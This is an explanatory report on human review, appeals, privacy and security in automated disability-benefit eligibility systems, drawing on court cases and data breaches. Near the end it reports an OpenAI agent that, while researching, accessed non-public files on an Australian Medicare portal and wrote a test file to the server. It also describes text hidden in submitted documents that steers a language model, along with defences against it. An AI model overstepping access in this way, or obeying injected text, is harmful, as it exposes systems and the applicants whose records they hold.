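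The department responded with an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court reversed that finding because the rule had not violated the express terms of his order (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). A permanent rule took effect in October 2018. The judge found that the department had adopted it properly and lifted the ban, which made the last appeal moot (Arkansas Supreme Court, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). Although the Idaho court had found the tool itself unreliable, the Arkansas rulings did not decide whether the algorithm's hours matched what people needed.

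A separate federal case was about what Arkansas told individuals. *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, reports a ruling that the department had given inadequate notice of how it now determined hours in a programme of more than 7,000 people. Arkansas had also failed to give proper public notice of the new rule, which serves a different purpose from a letter about one person's hours.

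Arkansas could not simply go back to relying on nurses. The federal Medicaid agency told the state that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Letting nurses override a standard assessment if they gave written reasons might have addressed that objection.

### Appeals against private Medicare plans

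The largest set of figures on appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans in place of ordinary Medicare. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted almost 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Plans refused about 3.2 million of them in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and the plans reversed their decisions in 81.7% of those appeals. In 2024, the figures were 11.5% and 80.7%, so plans reversed about 9% of all refusals on appeal.

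These figures cover every refusal, whether made by a doctor, a clerk or an algorithm, so they cannot show whether automated refusals are worse. As with the Australian aged care reviews, the people who appeal are not typical of everyone who is refused, so the figures also do not mean that four in five refusals are wrong.

Figures from the US health department's inspector general show how far the overturn rate on appeal can be from the error rate across all refusals. Its 2018 report found that people appealed only about 1% of refusals from 2014 to 2016, and that plans overturned 75% of those they appealed. For a 2022 report, its reviewers examined a sample of requests refused during one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The years and methods differ, but the 13% figure is much closer to an error rate. If it applied to the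 refusals of 2023, hundreds of thousands of people would still have been wrongly refused.

Lawyers have also treated an overturn rate as an error rate. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that UnitedHealth used it to cut off payment for nursing home stays that doctors considered necessary. They put the tool's error rate at over 90% because that share of appealed refusals had been reversed, but they also said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Results from such a small group are weak evidence about the other 99.8%. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

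In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims. The remaining two are about the contract, because UnitedHealth's policy documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case may depend on how much those people decided, which is also the central issue in any human review. The judge excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process and did not rule on whether the tool's predictions were accurate. Patients have brought a similar suit against Humana in Kentucky over the same tool.

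In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage plans that an algorithm may assist with a coverage decision, but the decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. A prediction based on other patients is not a sufficient reason to end someone's care.

### How few errors appeals correct

In the invented programme, suppose applicants appeal 10% of the 270 wrongful refusals that reviewers confirmed, and 80% of those appeals succeed. About 22 people get their equipment, and 248 wrongful refusals stand. If every appeal succeeded, the number corrected would rise only to 27, whereas doubling the share of people who appeal would raise it to about 43.

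If ten people whom the programme had rightly refused also appealed and lost, it would have overturned 22 of the 37 refusals appealed, or 59%. Yet of all the refusals that reviewers had confirmed, only about 10% were wrong. A manager would be mistaken to conclude from the 59% that the tool is dreadful, or from the 37 appeals that nearly everyone is satisfied.

Contacting people before they have to appeal would probably help more than improving the hearings. Staff at the invented programme would need about 460 hours a year to spend ten minutes with each of the 2,769 people whose refusal it confirmed, going through the reasons and asking whether anything was missing. They would reach people who would never have appealed. Staff could message applicants who cannot use the phone, or speak to a relative.

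### Help, and continued service

In Idaho, a department official testified that participants had planning teams and service coordinators to support them. But nobody paid the team members or coordinators for time spent on appeals, and 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. The official answered "I'm not aware that we do anything" when asked how the department made sure those participants' appeals were filed.

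One coordinator said she spent hours on an appeal collecting documents and persuading providers to testify, and the hearing itself usually took another two to four hours. Most of her clients could not read the notice. The US District Court for the District of Idaho concluded that the department had to get a competent person to commit to helping with the appeal before it confirmed a cut, rather than just hope for volunteers. An agency could apply the same rule to anyone whose disability makes an appeal difficult, and pay independent helpers so that they are free to criticise its decision.

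People who already receive a service also need it to continue while they appeal. Someone who loses a carer for three months may be in hospital before she wins. Under federal Medicaid rules, the service generally continues if the person requests a hearing before the cut takes effect, but the state may try to recover the cost if she loses. That risk could easily deter someone with a good case. The Arkansas Department of Human Services later proposed a rule making continuation automatic unless the person opts out, which would protect people who don't know to ask. An agency should also promise not to reclaim the money from anyone who appealed honestly.

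A new applicant has no service to continue during an appeal, but the agency can sometimes provide one temporarily. The man in the invented example could borrow a speech device until his appeal is over. The loan would also produce better evidence than another report, because the appeal body could see what he can say with the device that he could not say with the board.

### Why the appeal body must not rerun the tool

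An appeal body that runs the same answers through the same tool confirms only that the software works as programmed, which the applicant may never have disputed. It is reasonable to correct a wrong answer and run the tool again, provided the appeal body treats the new result as only part of the evidence. But correcting answers would not help the man who was refused a speech device if the tool counts a picture board as sufficient for anyone who can point.

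The person hearing the appeal should have had no part in the original decision. She should read the evidence and hear from the applicant before she looks at the tool's recommendation, for the same reason that reviewers should record a first judgement before seeing it. She also needs the power to award the device herself. Idaho's hearing officers could only send a case back, so a participant could win the hearing and still depend on the official who had refused him.

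Both sides should be able to see the answers the tool used, the rule it applied and any manual needed to interpret them. Publishers object that people will learn which answers bring more money. The Idaho court addressed that concern by limiting disclosure to the relevant pages and allowing a protective order. Assessors can also ask for evidence, so the risk that some applicants will exaggerate is a poor reason to stop everyone else from checking the arithmetic.

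Successful appeals, like overrides, should go to the staff who maintain the tool, so that they can reopen similar refusals, including those of people who never appealed.

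## Limiting what data is collected and who may use it

Most safeguards for human review require an agency to keep and reuse personal data. An agency can reopen an old refusal only if it still has the applicant's file, and someone must then reread it. Reviewers need the original documents, testers need past cases, and appeal bodies need to know what the tool showed. Each use gives more people access to facts that the applicant disclosed only to get a wheelchair or extra time in an examination.

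### What a file reveals

The table shows what might be in the file of the invented applicant with multiple sclerosis who asked for a powered wheelchair.

| Document | What the programme needs from it | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's letter | How her illness affects her arms and legs | Past treatment for depression |
| Therapist's home assessment | Whether she can push a manual chair, and whether a powered one fits through the doors | The state of the house and who sleeps where |
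| Husband's letter | Whether he can help her move around | His back injury and the strain on the marriage |
| Benefit statement | That she lives in the area | Her income and debts |

A file on an educational accommodation may also include test scores, a psychologist's report and teachers' comments on behaviour, often about a child who had no say in what went into it.

A tool can also infer things that nobody disclosed. A list of medicines may point to an illness the doctor left out, and a series of short tenancies may suggest that someone fled a violent partner. Some inferences will be wrong. For example, six months without a medical appointment could look like recovery when the applicant had no transport. She can ask the agency to correct a wrong date of birth, but she is unlikely to know about a wrong inference. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data revealing sensitive facts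 indirectly gets the same protection as data stating them. An order for incontinence pads therefore probably counts as health data, even if it names no illness.

Eligibility criteria largely determine how much data an agency has to collect. From 2027, many adults on Medicaid must work or volunteer for 80 hours a month unless they are medically frail. Jefferson Public Radio's *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026) reports that federal guidance also required frail people to show that their condition significantly impaired their ability to meet this requirement. A judge rejected this extra test in October 2026. A diagnosis may now be enough for some conditions, whereas the guidance would have required states to collect evidence about each person's capacity to work. But the judge upheld a rule that states must reject proof based on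 a diagnosis more than a year old, so someone with permanent sight loss may have to send new medical evidence about a condition that has not changed.

### How much of the file a reviewer should see

Reviewers need the full file to catch errors, but privacy is a reason to show them as little as possible. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". A reviewer who sees only the tool's recommendation does not have adequate data for a review, so an agency cannot use the principle to justify showing reviewers nothing else.

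The agency can give reviewers the whole file or hide details that are irrelevant to the eligibility criteria. It can also give access in stages, so that a reviewer starts with the documents that normally show whether the applicant meets the criteria and opens the others if she needs them.

The next table compares these options for the 3,000 recommended refusals in the assistive-technology programme, 450 of which are wrong. The programme and all its figures are invented. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrong refusals when they can see the evidence of the error, and none when they cannot. In 90 of the 450 wrong refusals, that evidence is in a document that seems irrelevant, such as the husband's letter about his back. Under access by stage, reviewers open the remaining documents in one in five cases, including 60 of those 90.

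| Reviewer's access | Whole files opened | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3,000 | 270 | 180 |
| By stage | 600 | 252 | 198 |
| Some details hidden | 0 | 216 | 234 |

Compared with access by stage, full access exposes 2,400 more people's whole files and corrects 18 more refusals. That is probably worth it for a powered wheelchair but probably not for a handheld magnifier, because going without a wheelchair does more harm than having a professional bound by confidentiality read an irrelevant letter. The programme could therefore require reviewers to open every document before they refuse expensive or essential equipment, and use access by stage for everything else. Reviewers should be able to open the remaining documents with one click and a short reason, because if they need a manager's permission, they will ask for it less often than they should.

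Even full access should mean everything submitted for this decision, not the applicant's entire medical record.

If the tool chooses which details to hide, it may hide evidence of its own mistakes. For example, a tool that wrongly treats fatigue as irrelevant would hide the passage about fatigue. The agency should instead write a fixed list of fields to hide, such as religion, ethnic origin and the applicant's photograph. Hiding these might also make selective adherence less likely, since a reviewer cannot apply a stereotype to a characteristic she doesn't know about, though names and addresses can reveal it. The staff who test the review still need some of these fields to compare results between groups, so the agency should keep them accessible to testers but not to reviewers.

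### European and American privacy law

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. A public wheelchair programme can usually rely on the exceptions for social protection or for health and social care, if national law supports them. Fewer exceptions apply to solely automated decisions, so the agency has a reason to call a human review meaningful when it is not.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Its examples include large-scale use of health data and systematic automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal effects. A programme with 10,000 medical files and a tool that recommends refusals would almost certainly need an assessment. The agency has to describe the processing, justify it, assess the risks and say how it will reduce them. It should count wrongful refusals among those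 risks, or the assessment will favour hiding documents even when that makes the review worse.

The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that would hold such a file. In the United States, protection depends on who holds the file. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, healthcare providers that bill electronically, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and firms working for any of them. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education.

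| Who holds the record | HIPAA | FERPA |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid agency, or a supplier billing it electronically | Covered | Outside |
| Charity that lends wheelchairs and bills nobody | Usually outside | Outside |
| Public school, including its nurse | Usually outside for student records | Covered |
| Private school without federal education money | Usually outside | Outside |
| Testing company that receives records from the student | Usually outside | Usually outside |
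| Software vendor | Covered if it handles health records for a covered body | Bound mainly through the school |

A student's diabetes diagnosis can be covered by HIPAA at the doctor's office, by FERPA at school, and by neither when the student sends it to a testing company. State law may cover some cases that neither federal law does.

HIPAA generally limits the use of records to the minimum necessary. This limit applies to coverage decisions, but not when doctors share records for treatment. FERPA lets a school share records without consent with staff who have a "legitimate educational interest" in them. A vendor can count as staff if it does work the school would otherwise do itself and the school directly controls how the vendor uses the records. A school that buys a plan-writing tool without checking what happens to the records may well lack that control.

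### Data matching and fraud control

Data matching links records that different agencies hold about the same person, usually by name, date of birth or an identity number. It can save an applicant from proving her address twice. But agencies collect data at different times and for different purposes, and a category made for one purpose may mislead when used for another. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* explains that the group eligible for Medicaid payment of emergency care includes undocumented immigrants and some people who are in the country lawfully. Anyone who treated that group as a list of undocumented people would misidentify those who are there lawfully.

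Matching also produces many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of the invented programme's 10,000 applicants have lied about where they live, and a match with another agency's records flags 90 of them, along with 495 (5%) of the 9,900 honest applicants. About 85% of the flags are then wrong, even though the match classified 95% of applicants correctly.

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, decided claims with no person involved and treated such flags as findings. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that it accused more than 40,000 people of fraud over two years. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The system worked from incomplete data and did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy.

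Benefit fraud can still be a serious problem. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, and attributes most benefit fraud today to organised criminals. The pandemic thieves often used stolen identities. An agency can look for these by checking identity documents and bank accounts, without searching anyone's medical history.

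When a data match contradicts an application, the agency should ask the applicant about the discrepancy before acting. The US Privacy Act similarly requires federal agencies, in many benefit matches, to verify the information independently and give the person a chance to respond, but the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

A person who reviews a match also needs time to resolve it. In 2026, federal agents looking for noncitizen voters had at most 12 minutes for each flagged person, according to Boston 25 News' *Federal judge orders Trump administration to halt noncitizen voting investigation*. The judge found that errors were highly likely even under the best conditions, because no federal database records the citizenship of US residents, and thought the time limit made them more likely. A reviewer is unlikely to obtain someone's naturalisation papers in 12 minutes, though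 that may be enough time to correct a mistyped date of birth.

### Benefit records in immigration enforcement

The most important current disputes over reuse concern US immigration enforcement. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2025 CMS signed an agreement covering the personal data of nearly 80 million Medicaid patients with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. A group of states sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria observed that ICE mainly wanted current addresses, but that CMS appeared to have given it access to all information about all patients.

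The judge later allowed much narrower sharing. Under the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), ICE may receive only the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people from the 22 suing states who are in the country unlawfully. If CMS cannot separate these details from health records or from data about citizens, it may not share them. The judge found that federal statutes entitle ICE's parent department to the basic details, and that HIPAA's regulations and the Privacy Act make exceptions for law enforcement. A clinic therefore can't accurately assure patients that HIPAA will keep their address from ICE.

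The order did not prevent improper sharing. In January 2026, CMS sent ICE data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). ICE passed the data to Palantir, an analytics firm whose ELITE app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. CMS later sent the same data again by mistake. Fortune describes a report that ELITE draws on Medicaid data and gives each address a "confidence score", so an address someone gave to get medical care can be used as evidence in an immigration enforcement tool.

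Chhabria temporarily paused the sharing in May. In September he ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's). *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that he also told the two sides to agree on the scope of his order, because he was unsure how it should treat people with temporary protection who came to the US as children.

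Rulings on other programmes have gone both ways:

- **Food assistance.** In February 2026, a California court barred the US Department of Agriculture from withholding administrative funds from states that refused to hand over applicants' data. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture* explains that the law first requires the department and the states to agree on a data and security protocol. The department has also sued for the data in four states, and a California judge declined to stop those suits, according to Mealey's' *States, D.C. Can’t Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (2026).
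- **Cash assistance for families.** In September 2026, a Washington judge refused to block a policy that lets immigration authorities see recipients' records. RedState's *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access* (2026) notes that he did not decide whether the policy was lawful. The states had predicted that families would leave the programme out of fear, which he found plausible but unproven.
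- **Other federal aid.** A New York judge refused to block similar sharing by the federal health department because the nonprofits challenging it had not shown irreparable harm, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

An agency cannot control these rulings, but it can avoid collecting immigration status when the law does not make it a criterion. NPR Illinois' *Illinois attorney general claims victory in lawsuit against Trump administration* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge struck down the government's attempt to make services such as homeless shelters and the Head Start preschool programme check immigration status. The government may try again through formal rulemaking. Where status is a criterion, the agency may only need to record "meets the residence rule, checked 4 March", not keep a copy of the passport.

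These limits protect applicants only partly, because ICE mainly wants addresses and a programme cannot deliver a wheelchair without one. The programme should tell applicants who may obtain their data, even though some will then decide not to apply. If it also tracks applications before and after a change in data sharing, it will have the sort of evidence that the Washington judge found missing.

### Vendors and general chatbots

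A vendor has good reason to want applicants' files, because the cases in which reviewers corrected its tool are the best guide to the tool's faults. But it can also use those files to train a product it sells to other customers, which doesn't help the applicants. Under the GDPR, a vendor working for an agency may use the data only on the agency's instructions, and needs its own legal basis to use it for its own purposes. HIPAA is looser in that it no longer covers data once a vendor has properly removed identifying details, so the contract has to specify whether the vendor may remove them and keep the de-identified data.

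Training is hard to reverse because deleting a file does not delete what a model learned from it, and a language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. The agency should therefore send the vendor only the wrong answer, the correct one and the relevant page with names removed, and forbid any use except repairing the agency's own tool. It should also forbid the vendor from combining applicants' records with purchased data. Gilman reports that vendors of fraud detection systems mix government and private data, most of which companies gathered without people's knowledge or informed consent.

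Staff can bypass all these terms by pasting a case file into a general chatbot. A reviewer with 15 minutes to read a 40-page file may do this to get a summary. Depending on the account, the chatbot's owner may store the text or train on it. Deleting the name is often not enough to hide the person's identity. For example, neighbours could easily recognise a 12-year-old with a rare muscle disease at a village school.

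Pasting records into a chatbot also damages the review. The chatbot's summary may sway the reviewer, but it isn't in the agency's log, so neither the applicant nor an appeal body can check it for mistakes. A ban is unlikely to work if reviewers still have 15 minutes to read 40 pages. The agency should give them more time. If they need summaries, it should provide a tool that saves each summary with the case, under a contract that forbids training on the files.

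### Records of reviewers' decisions

The log also creates a new set of health data. An entry such as "Refused because her depression makes her unsafe in a powered chair" reveals as much as the doctor's letter, and more staff may be able to see it. Where possible, reviewers should cite the page and the criterion instead of repeating the diagnosis, but the applicant still needs the full reason in her refusal letter.

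The log also monitors staff, since it shows how fast each reviewer works, when she takes breaks and how often she disagrees with the tool. If managers rank reviewers by these figures, reviewers may avoid justified overrides or open documents only to create a record. That would make the log less useful for testing and probably make decisions worse. The agency should record actions within the case and leave out keystrokes and webcam images. Testers can work with codes instead of reviewers' names, and a manager should need a specific reason, such as a complaint, to look up one person. The agency should tell reviewers all this in advance. Reviewers also have rights under the GDPR over data about themselves, so the impact assessment should cover reviewers too.

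Test cases built from old files create another copy of applicants' data. Changing the names and dates, as suggested earlier, may not disguise someone with a rare condition. The agency should also change other details that do not affect the right answer, or leave that case out.

### How long to keep the records

The agency should keep enough data to check and correct a decision for as long as somebody can realistically challenge it, and delete the rest sooner. The retention periods in the table are invented for the assistive-technology programme. A real agency has to fit them to its appeal deadlines and any public records laws.

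| Record | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full file | One year after the last appeal deadline or the end of any court case | The applicant may need to prove what she sent |
| Equipment details after an award | Until the equipment is replaced | Repairs and safety recalls |
| Tool's version and result, answers on each criterion, cited pages, reviewer's reasons | Six years | Faults in a tool can take years to emerge |
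| Times and documents opened | 18 months, longer if an appeal is open | One yearly test and most appeals |
| Test cases made from old files | Two years | Reviewers start to recognise them |

In Idaho, more than four years passed between the lawsuit and the ruling that the budget tool was unreliable. An agency that had deleted its decision records after a year could not have worked out whose budgets to correct. That is a reason to keep even medical evidence for six years, although six years is a long time to hold even a few pages of it. The EU's AI Act will require agencies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but many appeals take longer than that.

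Deleting records can also protect the agency by destroying evidence of its mistakes. The agency should therefore stop deleting the affected records as soon as somebody sues or staff find a fault in the tool. It should also offer refused applicants a copy of their file before deleting it, since someone with a progressive illness, for example, may well apply again.

Deletion works only if the agency knows where the copies are. After ICE deleted Medicaid data it should not have had, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had a copy, according to New Hampshire Public Radio. Officials were asked how they had made sure that contractors purged the data, and they said they had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and deleted it from the chat. Palantir says it purged the data. An eligibility programme can avoid much of this problem by keeping each file in one system and sending colleagues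 a link instead of an attachment.

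## Securing applicants' records against theft and tampering

Keeping all files in one system prevents stray copies, but one break-in can then expose everyone who has ever applied. An intruder may steal the records or change them, and a changed record can cause a wrongful refusal that looks like an ordinary decision.

### Why eligibility records attract thieves

An eligibility system brings together facts that most organisations hold separately. A benefits agency may have an applicant's bank account number, diagnosis, income and identity number. Rhode Island's RIBridges system, for example, manages Medicaid, food assistance, cash assistance for families and help with childcare, according to the Rhode Island Department of Administration's *RIBridges Alert*.

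The harm also lasts, because the hypothetical wheelchair applicant will always have multiple sclerosis, whereas a bank can replace a stolen card number within days. Years later, a fraudster could phone her, mention her wheelchair and ask for her bank details to arrange a repair. Agencies often offer victims credit monitoring, which might reveal a loan in her name but would not prevent that call or stop an employer from learning about her illness.

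The risk from a data breach may outlast the company that lost the data. MediSecure, an Australian provider of electronic prescriptions, disclosed an attack in 2024 that exposed personal and health information about 12.9 million people. The breach eventually forced the company into administration, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Breaches in Rhode Island and Minnesota

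The consultancy Deloitte operates RIBridges for Rhode Island. FEI Systems manages MnCHOICES, which Minnesota uses to assess people who need long-term care and to plan their support. The figures in the table come mainly from the Rhode Island Governor's Office's *Third-Party Findings on RIBridges Data Breach Released* (2025) and the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Notification of Unauthorized Access of Private Information* (2026). The list of data at risk in Rhode Island comes from a letter by the State of Rhode Island.

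| | RIBridges | MnCHOICES |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 644,401 | 303,965 |
| Route in | A stolen Deloitte username and password | An authorised account at a healthcare provider |
| First unauthorised access | 2 July 2024 | 28 August 2025 |
| Discovery | 4 December 2024, after 155 days | 18 November 2025, after 82 days |
| Data at risk | Names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, bank details, health information | Names, addresses, birth dates, Medicaid numbers, last four digits of Social Security numbers |

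Neither state mentioned automated decisions as a cause in its account. An agency that decided every case by hand but kept its files on the same system would have been just as exposed.

Neither state discovered its own breach. FEI noticed the unusual activity in Minnesota. In Rhode Island, the hackers announced the breach on their blog, and Deloitte told the state the next day. Ocean State Media's *RIBridges Firewall Worked. But Forensic Report Says Hundreds of Alarms Went Unnoticed* (2025) reports that the firewall raised 397 alerts in November as the hackers copied files to their own server. Nobody acted on these alerts, which averaged about 22 a day over the 18 days of copying.

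Rhode Island's first list of victims was also wrong. CrowdStrike, the security firm that investigated, ruled out 114,879 people and found 107,757 whom the state had missed. About 30,000 of those had never applied for benefits through RIBridges. The system had their details because it was the state's only connection to the Social Security Administration, so other agencies' files passed through it.

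The Minnesota user opened the records of about 12,000 people a day, on average, for 25 days. The user saw additional information for 1,206 people, according to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Details* (2026). The department's longer letter lists income, benefits and eligibility. Neither letter lists diagnoses, but a name in MnCHOICES suggests that the person has sought long-term care. The department has found no evidence of misuse and is monitoring bills for fraud.

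In a third breach, in December 2025, hackers compromised more than 400,000 documents in Manage My Health, a private patient portal in New Zealand. Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach* (2026) reports that many patients had not known they had an account, and that a flaw had saved hospital information into accounts nobody had activated. The privacy commissioner found that the portal and the public health service had too few security controls. His second report describes AI as an emerging risk that could worsen existing weaknesses.

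### The OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

A fourth incident did involve AI, but it apparently exposed no patient records. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending when it opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the deputy prime minister said the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual patient records.

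Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives more detail from documents the government released in November. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or passwords, or deleted anything.

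Security researchers have questioned whether the agent hacked anything. Martin (2026) reports in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no sign-in, so the agent may simply have followed the site's code to that address. But the documents show that Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability, and OpenAI described a way to make the server carry out instructions. The lack of a sign-in could explain how the agent reached the server, but it does not obviously explain how the agent wrote a file there.

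That test file is the most worrying detail for an eligibility programme, because an outsider who can write to an eligibility server may be able to alter applicants' records as well as read them. The file does not prove that the agent could have changed the statistics.

### Tampering with answers, rules and documents

None of these accounts describes an intruder changing anyone's eligibility. Tampering may be rare, but it is harder to notice than theft, because thieves often announce what they have taken.

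Changing one answer normally affects one applicant. If somebody alters the entry for her arm strength, a reviewer who reads the therapist's report can see that the entry doesn't match it.

An altered rule can affect many applicants even though every entry in their records still matches their documents. Suppose somebody changes a threshold in the invented programme's tool so that it wrongly recommends 200 more refusals a year. That is about four more refusals a week than the usual 58, too few to stand out from normal variation.

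The agency should require two people to approve any change to the rules, and check every day that the tool is running the approved version. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, makes the daily check easy because it changes when the file does. But a matching checksum does not show that the approved rules are right or that nobody has altered the data they use, so the agency should also rerun a fixed set of old cases every night and investigate any result that changes without an approved reason.

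With 100 randomly chosen cases, this test would have an 87% chance of detecting a change that affects 2% of applicants, but only a 39% chance of detecting one that affects 0.5%. The agency can improve those odds by choosing cases close to each threshold. Seeded cases may also expose an altered rule, though probably more slowly.

If the agency finds that someone has altered the tool's rules, it should restore the approved rules and reopen the decisions the tool made with the altered ones. It should not take equipment back from someone who had no part in the tampering.

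A submitted document can also contain text meant to influence a language model's answer, and the model may treat that text as an instruction instead of evidence. The applicant may not know the text is there, since a supplier or someone else could have prepared the document.

Filters are unlikely to catch every such passage, so the main defence is to limit what the model can do. It can answer fixed questions about a document and cite pages, but it should not be able to approve a case, change a record or send a message. Software can also compare the text visible on the page with the text stored in the file, and alert the reviewer to differences. She should then read the original and disregard the model's answers about it.

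Such a difference does not prove cheating, because accessible documents often contain image descriptions that only a screen reader announces. Applicants for assistive technology are especially likely to send such documents. A rule that refused every file with hidden text would penalise people for using the equipment the programme provides.

### Access and sign-in

The first control is to let each person open only the records their job requires. A reviewer needs the files assigned to her, and a care provider needs those of its own clients. The Minnesota user had permission to see limited data but evidently could open far more. Under this control, a reviewer can still see everything in her assigned files. When she covers for a sick colleague, the software can let her open an unassigned file if she gives a reason, and it can notify a manager.

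Unused accounts also need attention. Manage My Health kept dormant accounts for 24 months, and the commissioner recommended deleting patients' details after three months if they never activated their accounts. An agency should close a staff account on the day its owner leaves.

Strong sign-in requires something besides a password, such as a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. In Rhode Island, CrowdStrike did not have complete records of these second checks, which makes it hard to tell whether they failed or the hackers got around them. The agency should offer several methods, because someone who cannot see a code or type it quickly may otherwise lose access to her application.

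### Logs and alerts

Logs should go immediately to a separate system where neither reviewers nor the people who run the eligibility system can edit them. Otherwise, an intruder with an administrator's password could erase the evidence.

The logs also have to last until the investigation is finished. Under Rhode Island's policy, vendors must keep records of sign-ins and remote access for at least six months. The hackers entered on 2 July and CrowdStrike began work on 16 December, so a vendor that kept records for only six months could have deleted the earliest entries during the investigation. The 18 months suggested for the invented programme's access records would have been enough.

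The software should send an alert when someone opens an unusual number of files. A reviewer in the invented programme who spends 30 minutes on each case opens about 15 files a day. She would rarely trigger an alert set at 40 files a day, but someone opening files at the average pace in Minnesota would have triggered it within minutes. A thief could avoid the alert by opening 39 files a day and still get through a year's 10,000 applications in about 256 working days, so the software should also report anyone who repeatedly opens files not assigned to them.

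The agency should name the person on duty to respond to alerts, set a deadline for responding, and occasionally trigger a harmless test alert to check that the person meets it. Someone should also read reports from outsiders every day. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to a public inbox, where Services Australia first noticed it almost 36 hours later.

### What to require of vendors

A contract should require the vendor to report a suspected breach within a day, keep its logs and give them to investigators. Rhode Island already had a policy on logs, yet investigators did not get all of them. The agency should ask for one randomly chosen day's logs every few months to find any problem before an attack. It also needs staff who can understand the logs. After the breach, Rhode Island's officials asked for 15 more IT employees, including a technical lead for RIBridges.

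Compensation is a poor substitute for these checks. Deloitte settled a class action by 735,501 people for $6.3 million, according to Paubox, which sells email security to healthcare organisations. That is less than $9 each before legal fees. Deloitte denied wrongdoing.

Organisations that do not work for the agency can also lose its identity numbers. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the federal auditor wants Services Australia to be told promptly when others lose numbers for Medicare or for Centrelink, Australia's benefits service. The agency could then watch for false claims that use them.

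### Continuing without the system

Rhode Island took RIBridges offline on 13 December 2024. The state's Department of Human Services still issued January's food and cash assistance, and extended its call centre's hours for three days. Staff processed benefits on paper into January, and in April the department's head told legislators that the system was fully working again, according to Ocean State Media's *After RIBridges Breach, Rhode Island State Agencies Share High Tech Wish Lists* (2025).

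The state also postponed Medicaid renewals. According to Tufts Health Plan, a health insurer, people whose deadline fell between 31 December and 31 January could disregard it and wait for a new notice. The new notice gave them until March to reply. This is the right default because nobody should lose care for missing a deadline while the agency's system is down.

New applications are harder to handle during an outage. The invented programme has planned enough review hours to decide only a little over a third of its applications by hand, so nearly 500 people would join a queue in a four-week outage. The programme should arrange in advance to borrow staff. It also needs printed criteria, blank forms and a way to apply by phone, since some blind applicants cannot use a paper form.

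The agency should practise its plan for responding to an attack once a year, and test whether it can restore its records from a backup that intruders cannot reach from the main system. New Zealand's privacy commissioner gave similar advice, warning that writing a plan during an attack makes the attack more stressful for customers and staff.

### Notices that disabled people can read

A breach notice should arrive quickly, but it must also be accurate. Rhode Island's Attorney General's Office says state law requires notice within 30 days of discovering a breach. Letters to the people CrowdStrike identified later were dated 22 May 2025, more than five months after Deloitte first alerted the state. An agency that knows which files hold whose data can warn the right people sooner.

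Minnesota sent letters about the breach 58 days after FEI reported it. The letter is a poor model for writing to people who may have a cognitive disability or little sight. The longer of its two versions lists "lock-in data, and spenddown data" without explaining either term, and both versions address disciplinary action by citing a statute. Both also give 30 October as the date the provider's access was removed, nearly three weeks before FEI detected the activity, without explaining the order of events. They offer copies by post or email but don't mention large print or audio.

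A plainer notice might begin, "Someone at a care provider looked at your records without a good reason. They saw your name, address, date of birth and Medicaid number." It could then warn, "If someone phones and asks for your bank details, hang up and call us." People should be able to check the agency's number somewhere other than the notice, because fraudsters can send fake ones.

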